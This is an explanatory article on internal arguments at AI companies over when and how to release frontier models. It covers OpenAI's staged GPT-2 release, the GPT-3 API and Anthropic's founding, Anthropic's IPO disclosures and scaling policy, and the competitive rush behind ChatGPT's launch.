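# Staff arguments over releasing or withholding frontier AI models

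## What a company decides when it releases a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them, and their staff disagree about when to release a new one to the public, and sometimes about whether to release it at all. Some staff argue that early release gives society time to adapt, shows the company how its model fails when people use it, and brings in money for the next one. Others argue that each launch pushes rivals to hurry and releases a tool that nobody can take back. The argument has been public since at least February 2019, when OpenAI held back most of a language model called GPT-2.

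### From internal use to open weights

Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it, in any form. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the forms of release on a scale from fully closed to fully open. A more open release makes a model easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder for the developer to control.

Internal deployment, where only the company that built the model uses it, is the most closed option. The company can stop using the model at any time, though if it has announced the model, it cannot take back the news that such a model is possible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff paused access to a model trained for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that pre-deployment testing (evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) had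 missed. They built new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access.

The next option is limited release, in which the company gives access only to selected outside organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI first let outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra this way in 2026. The company can cut off a partner at any time, provided the model stays on the company's own servers. Some unapproved people can still get access, as Solaiman noted, because approved users can share passwords or screens.

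A paid programming interface (API) lets other companies' software send requests to the model and get answers back. OpenAI opened its first in June 2020 to sell access to GPT-3. The company running the API sees the requests and answers, can limit how much each customer uses, and can close accounts. It cannot take back answers already given, and customers can learn things about the model that the company never published. Solaiman mentions, for example, that the open-source group EleutherAI worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models by testing them through the API.

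A research preview is a public release labelled as experimental and meant to gather feedback, usually through a website. It is technically as reversible as an API, since the company can change the model overnight or shut the site. But by the time the company does so, millions of people may have formed habits around the model, and competitors will have seen it.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training. The developer cannot undo the release, because deleting its own copy leaves the others in place. People who have those copies can also remove the safety controls. Weights can become public before a company chooses to release them. In 2022, Stability AI began by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

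A staged release makes one model more widely available over time, by releasing larger versions, adding features or letting more people use it. Iterative deployment is the wider policy of releasing successive models in small steps, so that the company and society learn from each before the next. *Beyond Release* (2025) is about the difference between what a model's maker permits and how far the model actually spreads, which also depends on whether people have the resources and skill to use it. Someone without the computers to run very large open weights can do little with them, but can use a free chat website with just a browser.

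### Who argues, who decides, and over what

Researchers, safety and policy staff, product teams, executives and board members all take part in these arguments, and their job titles are a poor guide to which side they will take. The seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement included Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who built the model, and Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy. They thanked Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, for comments on a draft. Researchers had a professional reason to object to the decision to withhold the full model, because AI researchers routinely share their software, as Shevlane noted in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation with GPT-2 as a case study.

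Solaiman found in 2023 that developers largely settled release questions on their own, with no standards body to guide them. Inside the company, the chief executive and a few senior colleagues usually make the final decision, though a board can in principle overrule them. They can also rewrite the policies that bind them. OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling catastrophic dangers. In April 2025, it changed the framework so that it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). As one alternative, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access, so that testers need not fear losing it for reporting unflattering results.

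Five claims do most of the work in these disputes. Each is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count against it.

| Claim | Supposed mechanism | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| For release: adaptation | People and governments meet each small advance and adjust before the next | Advances arrive faster than institutions change |
| For release: safety data | Real users expose failures and misuse that testers did not foresee, and the company fixes them | Testers could have found the same failures first, or the harm comes before the fix |
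| For release: revenue | Sales lengthen the commercial runway, the time a company can fund its work before it needs new money | The money mostly buys faster development, not safer models |
| Against release: rivals' speed | A launch makes competitors move faster and lower their safety standards (acceleration risk) | Competitors were already moving at that speed |
| Against release: misuse | People who intend harm gain a tool they could not have built | They do not use it, or can get an equivalent elsewhere |

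OpenAI made the safety-data case in general terms in 2022, after two years of selling API access. It wrote that misuse often took different forms than its staff had feared most, and that deployment had taught them far more than research alone could have. In 2019, with GPT-2, the company had started from the position in the last row of the table.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. Trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text, GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs. On familiar topics such as Brexit it produced a reasonable sample about half the time, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI nonetheless withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a much smaller version. Its staff worried that people would use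 the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

They did not claim to be preventing any of this for good. They conceded that other researchers could rebuild the model, and said that holding it back would only limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. They called the decision an experiment and said they were not sure it was right.

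The smallest version of GPT-2 had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May 2019 and one with 774 million in August. The full version, with 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI's early posts use slightly lower counts for the same models. OpenAI also shared the larger versions early with four university groups under a legal agreement.

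*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI's staff monitored public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation, and found people discussing how to abuse GPT-2 but none writing the code to do it. These people showed little technical understanding, and the report attributed much of the discussion to press coverage of the launch. It acknowledged that this monitoring would miss intelligence services and serious criminals, who do not plan on open forums. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of the four partners, trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and showed that it could produce propaganda for each ideology.

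Partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. In the final results, which OpenAI published with the November release, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version released in August scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the August version, withholding it gave readers little extra protection, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release it. Earlier Cornell research had found that 72 per cent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said in August that such findings made it more cautious.

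Detection went less well. A simple program for telling machine text from human text was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model but only 74 per cent for the largest, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A better detector reached about 95 per cent. OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent. A 95 per cent detector that erred equally often on human and machine text would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

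By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided against publishing his copy after talking to researchers, while a group at Brown University published theirs partly to show that it could be done. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's lead and at first held back the large versions of their own text generator, GROVER. By November other developers had released larger language models than GPT-2, but OpenAI finished its staged release anyway to give others a complete example.

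The nine months without visible harm may mean that the delay helped, or that GPT-2 was simply too unreliable to be worth a spammer's trouble. Many academic critics had called it too unreliable from the start, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The report cannot separate these explanations, because no comparable model was released all at once as a control and OpenAI was evaluating its own decision. The staged release did produce some things an immediate release would not have: a detector, the Cornell and Middlebury studies before the full model was out, and a template for sharing models with researchers. Some criticism did not depend on whether harm occurred. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether withholding was right but objected to hinting at dangers without backing the hints up. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* asked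 for the full model to be released at once.

### The 2025 quarrel over what GPT-2 meant

Six years later, OpenAI used the episode to explain its current approach. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, the company wrote that it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across all mental work) as arriving in one sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare is to practice by treating today's weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need, and OpenAI said this was why it had held back GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress, where the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one in use. It calls this approach iterative deployment, and the line that drew the most attention was "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

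Brundage, who had helped handle the GPT-2 release and later led a team on preparing for AGI, objected. He had left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years (Fortune, 2024). *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he praised most of the post but said that none of the caution over GPT-2 was based on expecting a sudden jump. In his view, OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one. He thought the new account was meant to set up a burden of proof in which "concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's request for comment.

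The documents of 2019 mostly support Brundage's account of the motive. The February announcement is about fake news, impersonation and spam, and does not mention a sudden leap to AGI. But the staff were also rehearsing for stronger models. They linked the decision to an expectation that safety concerns would reduce publishing in future, and they completed the sequence of releases in November for the sake of later developers. This gives OpenAI's account only partial support, because one can rehearse for stronger models without believing they will appear overnight. Brundage's account also simplifies the history slightly. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began using the phrase "staged release" in May, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's stance.

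In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi quoted a sharper version of the disputed passage than the one now on OpenAI's page. His quotation has "disproportionate" caution where the page has "outsized", and it lacks the word "initially", which the page now uses in saying that the company did not release GPT-2. He accepts iterative deployment for present models, but thinks OpenAI drew the wrong lesson. GPT-2 turned out harmless, and in his view the point of going step by step was to find that out while the company could still turn the model off. But each version of GPT-2 was a download, so OpenAI could not turn off the versions already released and could only withhold the next size. Releasing the model through an API would have let the company turn it off.

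Clark, who signed the 2019 announcement and later joined Anthropic, has conceded more than Brundage. In a 2024 essay, he argued that well-founded forecasts of AI harm eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how badly (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). That makes such forecasts a weak basis for current policy. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

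### How outsiders learn of these arguments

Unusually, everyone in that dispute was arguing from public documents. Most internal disputes leave little on the record, and the staff closest to them cannot always write freely. When Brundage left OpenAI, he said the company had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. Outsiders instead rely on a handful of sources.

Court records are the strongest source for wording, since emails are dated and witnesses testify under oath. But lawyers choose what to file in order to win, so a thread that helps neither side may never become public. Leaked messages also date from the time of the events, but they lose their context. A reader may see a reply without the question or mistake a joke for a plan, and the leaker had a reason for choosing that message.

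Books can compare many participants' memories, but usually years after the events. A vivid scene with dialogue may rest on one person's recollection of a meeting. People who left angry also tend to tell an author more than people who got their way and stayed.

When interviewees are named, readers can judge how a speaker's position might affect their account. Brundage had first-hand knowledge of GPT-2 and no employer to please, but he was defending a decision he had helped to make. Current staff still have an employer to please. Ziad Reslan was on OpenAI's product policy staff when he and Frazier discussed whether iterative deployment had always worked as intended on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Reslan, 2026).

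Employees who could lose their jobs will often speak only anonymously, which makes their claims harder to check. Half a dozen anonymous sources told *Fortune* in 2024 that OpenAI had never given its Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of systems more capable than humans, the 20 per cent of computing power it had promised. Readers cannot tell whether each source saw the allocations or all six heard about them from the same manager, in which case they amount to one source. The company's own records could at least confirm or refute a claim about computing power, whereas an unnamed employee's view of why an executive wanted an early launch is a guess about the executive's motives, however well placed the employee was.

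## Selling access to pay for the next model: GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic

The Brown University researchers who copied GPT-2 in 2019 estimated the computing cost at about $50,000, so OpenAI lost little money by holding the model back. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and the cloud company Lambda estimated that one training run would cost about $4.6 million at the lowest market prices. Donors could not keep paying for models on that scale, but investors and customers could, and they expected to use the models.

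### The commercial runway argument

The argument for selling access starts with the rising cost of training. Language models generally perform better when trained with more computing power and more text. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI researchers found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, more than a tenfold rise each year. Chips get cheaper much more slowly than that, so a laboratory that wants to keep building frontier models needs much more money every year.

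OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its founders announced $1 billion in pledges. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), the company disclosed that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk, the main donor, left in early 2018. GPT-3's training run cost roughly 90 times as much as GPT-2's. Another jump of that size would have put the next run above $400 million, about three times the total donations. This estimate is crude because the next model did not have to be so much larger, but a smaller jump would only have delayed the problem by a model or two.

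OpenAI said in March 2019 that it would need billions of dollars in the coming years. To raise more than donors would give, it set up a company under the non-profit's control that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would spend much of the money on Microsoft's computers. In the announcement, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover costs but would change the company's focus. OpenAI planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner, but by June 2020 it was selling a product.

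The last step in the argument is that a company has to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology changes society. OpenAI took this position in its 2018 charter, on the grounds that advocacy on policy and safety alone would not be enough. A laboratory without a frontier model cannot test safety methods on one, and rivals and governments have less reason to listen to it. This is the weakest step, because academics, regulators and outside testers all have some influence without training frontier models, and a company that funds itself by selling models may lose sight of the goals it wanted influence for.

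A company's runway is its cash divided by the amount by which its monthly spending exceeds its monthly income. A laboratory with $120 million and no income that spends $10 million a month has a year. If it sells $5 million of access a month, it has two years. But if its managers respond to the sales by training a larger model, and spending rises to $20 million a month, the runway falls to eight months, shorter than before the company sold anything. Revenue lengthens the runway only if spending rises by less than the revenue.

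### The quarrel over the GPT-3 API

OpenAI announced its API on 11 June 2020 in a post by Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder. They wrote that sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. They also argued that few outsiders could afford to run a model as large as GPT-3 themselves, and that OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily through an API than after publishing the weights.

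The journalist Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI staff for her book *Empire of AI* (2025). In her account, staff disagreed about selling access to GPT-3. The people around Dario Amodei, the research executive whose teams had built GPT-2 and GPT-3, wanted more time to study the model, while colleagues with a start-up outlook wanted to get it to customers.

Those who wanted to wait were defending the original reason for building the model early. A careful laboratory that reaches a capability first and keeps it private can study the dangers before anyone else has it. Selling access uses up that lead, because competitors see what is possible and customers start to find harmful uses. The argument for selling access was that, each month without customers, OpenAI spent Microsoft's money with little coming in, and its staff learned only from what they thought to try themselves.

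OpenAI went ahead but limited access, admitting users from a waiting list until November 2021. Developers had to submit applications for review before releasing them to the public, and reviewers considered how open-ended each one was and how much harm it could do. The company said it would close accounts that used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns. Staff later found customers misusing the model and were able to cut them off through the API.

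By the autumn of 2020 OpenAI was charging $400 a month for 10 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. At that price, about 1,000 customers would have had to subscribe for a year to bring in the $4.6 million Lambda had estimated, not counting the cost of the computers that answered their requests. The API could not pay for the next model soon, but it could show investors that people would buy access to one.

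Microsoft expanded its role in September 2020 by taking an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other customers could still send requests through the API, but only Microsoft received the model, to build into its own products. Neither company published the price. Musk complained on Twitter that this looked like the opposite of open. The licence was harder to justify to anyone who had accepted the API because OpenAI could switch it off, since Microsoft now had its own commercial reasons to use GPT-3 and could do so without OpenAI's servers.

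### The departures of late 2020

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who had helped lead the language project, and nearly a dozen others left OpenAI. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei has denied that they left because OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3.

Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that he had not left OpenAI over the Microsoft deal or over selling models, and that he had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself. His concern was how a company went about it. He thought it unproductive to keep arguing with somebody else's vision, and better to leave with people he trusted and try his own. In 2023 he told Fortune that the group who left with him believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scale alone would not give models good values, so safety work had to go alongside it. In 2025 he told the journalist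 Alex Kantrowitz more bluntly that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy, and that working for someone dishonest only contributes to something bad.

Hao gives more weight to the argument over GPT-3, which she treats as one of the disputes that set the safety-minded staff against the rest of the company. She also reports that the Amodeis distrusted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and complained to people around them that he had manipulated them.

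Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, in a 2026 account republished by To Vima, focus mostly on power and credit. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. Their account begins with a disagreement in 2016, in a San Francisco house that the Amodeis shared. Brockman argued that the makers of such an important technology had to tell the whole American public what was coming, while Amodei thought it better to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as how fast AI was advancing. Brockman later came to see this disagreement as the root difference between the two companies.

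In 2017, Hagey and Jin report, Brockman floated selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, and Dario Amodei was so appalled that he considered quitting. When Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, were not in charge. He then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Brockman wanted to join the language project, but the Amodeis kept him out, and Daniela offered to step down as co-leader if he joined. Dario also resented missing a meeting with Barack Obama. When Altman promoted Dario in November 2019, Altman told the board that Dario would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever and had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on."

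The API is not among these quarrels, although the worst of them happened while OpenAI was preparing it. By March 2020 the executives were on such bad terms that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another, and Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucracy to get her way. The Amodeis had shut Brockman out of the project that led to GPT-3, but in June he was one of the three people who announced the API, which sold access to the model. People on either side would have found it hard to separate their view of the API from their view of him.

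When Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said that to do so he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. These demands concerned authority, not when to release a model, which suggests that an agreement to test GPT-3 for longer would not have kept him. They do not show that safety was a pretext, since someone who thinks his colleagues are reckless will want to be able to bypass them.

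Amodei's last long memo is better evidence about the role of commerce because he wrote it at the time. As Hagey and Jin describe it, he distinguished companies that try to improve the world by selling products, such as OpenAI, from companies that do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI for the public good. He thought the best mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. This fits his later claim that he did not object to selling as such, but because he was complaining partly about the balance between the two, it fits less well with the idea that commerce played no part in the dispute.

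All three accounts include distrust of OpenAI's leadership, and none makes the API the only cause. They differ on how much principle was involved, and each has a weakness on that question. Amodei now runs a company whose reputation depends on his having left for good reasons. Hao, like Hagey and Jin, relied on people recalling bitter fights years later, when many of them worked for one of two rival companies. A quarrel over Amodei's titles and publicity also cannot explain why about a dozen other people gave up secure jobs to leave with him. Loyalty to him and shared beliefs about safety explain that better.

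### Anthropic sells its own models

Anthropic first raised money from investors, $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. It had a chatbot in 2022 but held it back, then launched Claude in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that a safety laboratory has reason to build such models because some dangers appear only in the most capable systems, and researchers need access to those systems to study them. This is the influence step of OpenAI's runway argument, and Anthropic made the rest of the argument to investors. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had told them its next model would require $1 billion in spending over 18 months, and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch.

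In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, which obliged it to publish its accounts. US securities rules require an auditor to check the annual figures in a prospectus but not the figures for part of a year. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. The most recent figures for both companies are these:

| Company | Period | Revenue | Audited? |
|---|---|---|---|
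| Anthropic | 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | Yes, as annual accounts in a prospectus |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | No |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | No |
| Anthropic | 31 October 2026 | $81 billion run rate | No |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | $50 billion annualised | No; from one unnamed source |

The 2025 figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and the half-year figure from the same newspaper's *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The next two figures come from *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). A run rate scales recent business up to a full year, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) warns against confusing it with annual revenue. Anthropic's sales over a full year have never come near $81 billion.

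OpenAI's number is even less certain. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) attributes it to a Reuters source who described what OpenAI had told investors, including a forecast of $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios had already reported nearly $70 billion in annual recurring revenue in September, also citing unnamed sources. Someone may have confused the forecast with the current figure, or the two reports may count different things.

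Amodei's 2020 memo offers a standard for judging Anthropic's spending, which is a company three-quarters devoted to the public good. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating costs on computing, according to the Los Angeles Times. It has not disclosed how much it spends on safety. The nearest available figure is from an earlier company statement, cited in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. That is far below three-quarters, though it does not measure the whole effort, because safety research also needs staff and some of it needs little computing.

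Selling models has also created demand for newer ones. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that it cannot stay at the frontier without a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, Wang and Soni reported. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of one recent quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a new model were delayed by six months, many customers would keep using the older one, so the loss would probably be smaller than 80 per cent. But some would leave, because many have no long-term contract and can easily switch to a rival's newer model.

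If a delayed model slowed sales, however, Anthropic would still have to pay for its computers. It has promised cloud and chip companies nearly $900 billion, and Yeni Şafak put the part it owes whatever happens at $417 billion or more. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors about this mismatch between variable income and fixed costs. In 2020 OpenAI's staff could argue that revenue would make the company freer, but by 2026 Anthropic had used its revenue, and the promise of more, to take on obligations that it could meet only with further revenue.

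### What Anthropic told investors about holding models back

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares in the United States. The cover pages of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company's directors can therefore legally defend delay for safety's sake, though the law does not require it.

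Anthropic told investors that it decides case by case whether to develop and deploy a model, and that after assessing a model it may delay its release, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) by Rohan Sharma, an adviser on AI standards. The company also acknowledged that it could not guarantee it would correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict, NDTV Profit reports, and that it might discover some of them only after release, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

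Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has warned its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals without such safety measures. Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from lawsuits, so they list many things that managers think unlikely. Even so, investors who have read this warning will find it harder to complain that they weren't told a model might arrive late.

A few people make the final decision. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessments and the resulting plans are adequate. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company,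 can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets these arrangements as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Sharma wants to know how the company would settle a disagreement between its managers, its board and its trust, and whether that process would still work when a delay was costing money.

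Outside shareholders have little say either way, because the ordinary shares carry a minority of the votes. Investors who dislike a delay cannot vote the founders out, but they can sell, which lowers the value of employees' shares and makes the next round of funding more expensive. This may affect employees most. The Paypers expects the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former staff, so a researcher who argues for a delay may now be putting her colleagues' savings, and her own, at risk.

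Anthropic has loosened the commitment it made in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that promise with roadmaps that the company publishes and grades itself against. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that investors valued the company at about $4 billion when it made the promise. The timing is consistent with the view that growth made the promise too expensive, but does not prove it. Rivals' models had also improved a great deal by 2026, so a pause by Anthropic alone would have protected the public less than it would have in 2023.

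Commercial pressure can also affect a model's safeguards without changing its release date. In September 2026 Anthropic said its new models would interrupt users less often, with 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60 per cent fewer on cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which was warning customers that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra might stop legitimate work. Fewer interruptions may mean that Anthropic's filters had become more accurate. But a more lenient filter would also interrupt users less and help sales, and customers cannot tell which change was made from the number of interruptions alone.

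Yet Anthropic has held models back while preparing to sell shares. In April 2026 it declined to release Claude Mythos to the general public, and in August it reported an apparently stronger internal system, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The need for revenue therefore does not always lead to a release. Fortune (2026) suggested that withholding Mythos could pay off in the long run, and a company gains something from announcing that it has a model too powerful to sell. But Anthropic had other models to sell at the time, so these cases do not show what it would do if withholding a model left it with nothing new to sell.

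Sharma suggests that boards model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch, to see whether it would cause a financial crisis. Public figures indicate that Anthropic could afford such a delay. Thezvi reports that it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and its share sales in November raised roughly another $105 billion. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion. With no revenue, it could have covered costs at that level for more than three years, though its computing contracts will raise them.

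A shortage of money, the original reason for selling access, no longer explains why Anthropic keeps releasing models. The remaining reason is competition. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace at which models improve, and ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company explained that his call was largely about future models able to automate AI research completely, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. After reading the S-1, thezvi concluded that Anthropic will not slow down unless its competitors do, and that it expects to lose to them if it does not get its models to build their successors.

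## Releasing before a rival does: the ChatGPT research preview

A company that delays a launch usually gains a little each week, as its staff find more faults and the next model comes closer, but it can lose much more in a day if a rival launches first and takes the users, press attention and investors. Managers can put off a launch for months while they believe that rivals are waiting too. When they hear that a rival is nearly ready, they may launch at once, although their own model is no better or safer than it was the week before. Four people familiar with events at OpenAI told Reuters that a rumour of this kind led the company to release ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

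### From a shelved project to a two-week sprint

According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), ChatGPT came about because OpenAI's staff struggled to train GPT-3 to produce exactly what users wanted. One team thought a chatbot would help because users' replies would show the model when it had done well. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman worked on the chat interface, which ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-3's successor. Other employees were building a separate "super-assistant".

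Early testers did not take to the chatbot. Brockman told Kahn that they did not know what to talk to it about. About 50 friends and relatives of the team tried it. Roughly one in ten used it every day, researcher Liam Fedus recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). OpenAI turned to chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. In the autumn of 2022 Altman and his colleagues shelved the general chatbot, according to a Forbes passage quoted by Willison (2025), and Brockman said that nobody at OpenAI had thought it really useful.

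OpenAI's managers also discussed releasing the assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, a much stronger model then in preparation, according to a June 2026 Reuters article that Inside Retail republished. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim remembered that some people wanted to wait for something more polished. GPT-4 was going to come with features such as web browsing, so a chatbot built on it would make a better first impression. Other companies had also embarrassed themselves with unfinished bots. Meta had just taken its Galactica model offline after it generated false research.

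In mid-November, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, according to Reuters. One person recalled the sudden deadline: "we got to ship this in two weeks".

Some weeks before the launch, OpenAI's executives spent an entire meeting on whether to release the chatbot. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described the meeting to CNBC a year later, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch* summarises his account. People were unsure whether a release was right or worth their time. OpenAI had few spare chips and thought of itself as a supplier of tools to developers and businesses. Altman favoured "just trying it" because he thought there was something important and personal about talking to a model in text.

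Lightcap, Kim and Fedus recalled objections that the product would be dull or embarrassing, or would waste computing power, but none that the model was dangerous. In the dispute over the GPT-3 API two years earlier, some staff had wanted more time to study a new capability, but many of them had since left to found Anthropic.

The accounts differ on who made the decision. Kim and Fedus said Schulman had the deciding vote and, with two weeks to go, chose the last day of November. Reuters' sources said Altman gave the order. Both accounts may be right, since Altman could have demanded a chatbot quickly and left Schulman to choose the date and the product. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Much of the system already existed, Kim said, but nobody had tested its security weaknesses, so the team concentrated on trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

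OpenAI called the launch a "low-key research preview", and Altman tweeted that it was an early demo with many limitations. Even inside the company, many employees who had not worked on ChatGPT, including some in safety roles, did not notice that it had come out, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Willison (2023). Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel based the article on interviews with ten current and former employees, as Tech Policy Press noted. The launch team had done its own safety testing, but staff who did not know about the launch could not have argued for postponing it.

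In an internal OpenAI poll, most employees guessed that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, The Verge reports, and when someone suggested a million, others called it wildly optimistic. The Atlantic described a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Turley, the head of product, said he would not have launched it just before a holiday if he had known how many people would use it.

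### How much the rumour explains

Reuters' account rests on anonymous people recalling events from more than three years earlier. The article was about the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepared to sell shares, which would encourage a reporter, and perhaps the sources, to put Anthropic at the centre of the story. But there is other evidence of the fear. The Verge cites an earlier New York Times report that some of the ChatGPT team worried competitors would bring new chatbots to market first.

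OpenAI's named insiders have mostly given other reasons. Forbes reported, based partly on its interview with Brockman, that the specialised chatbots had failed to win over people inside the company, while image generators such as Stable Diffusion had caused an explosion of interest in AI. Kim and Fedus said Altman and Schulman wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly. Anyone speaking for OpenAI would rather give these reasons than admit to rushing out a product because of a rumour.

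OpenAI may have had several of these motives at once, but they do not all explain the date. The failure of the specialised chatbots explains why OpenAI went back to the general one, and a belief in early release explains why it did not insist on perfection. Unlike either of these, a rumour that a rival was about to launch explains why OpenAI set a two-week deadline when a launch with GPT-4 was less than four months away.

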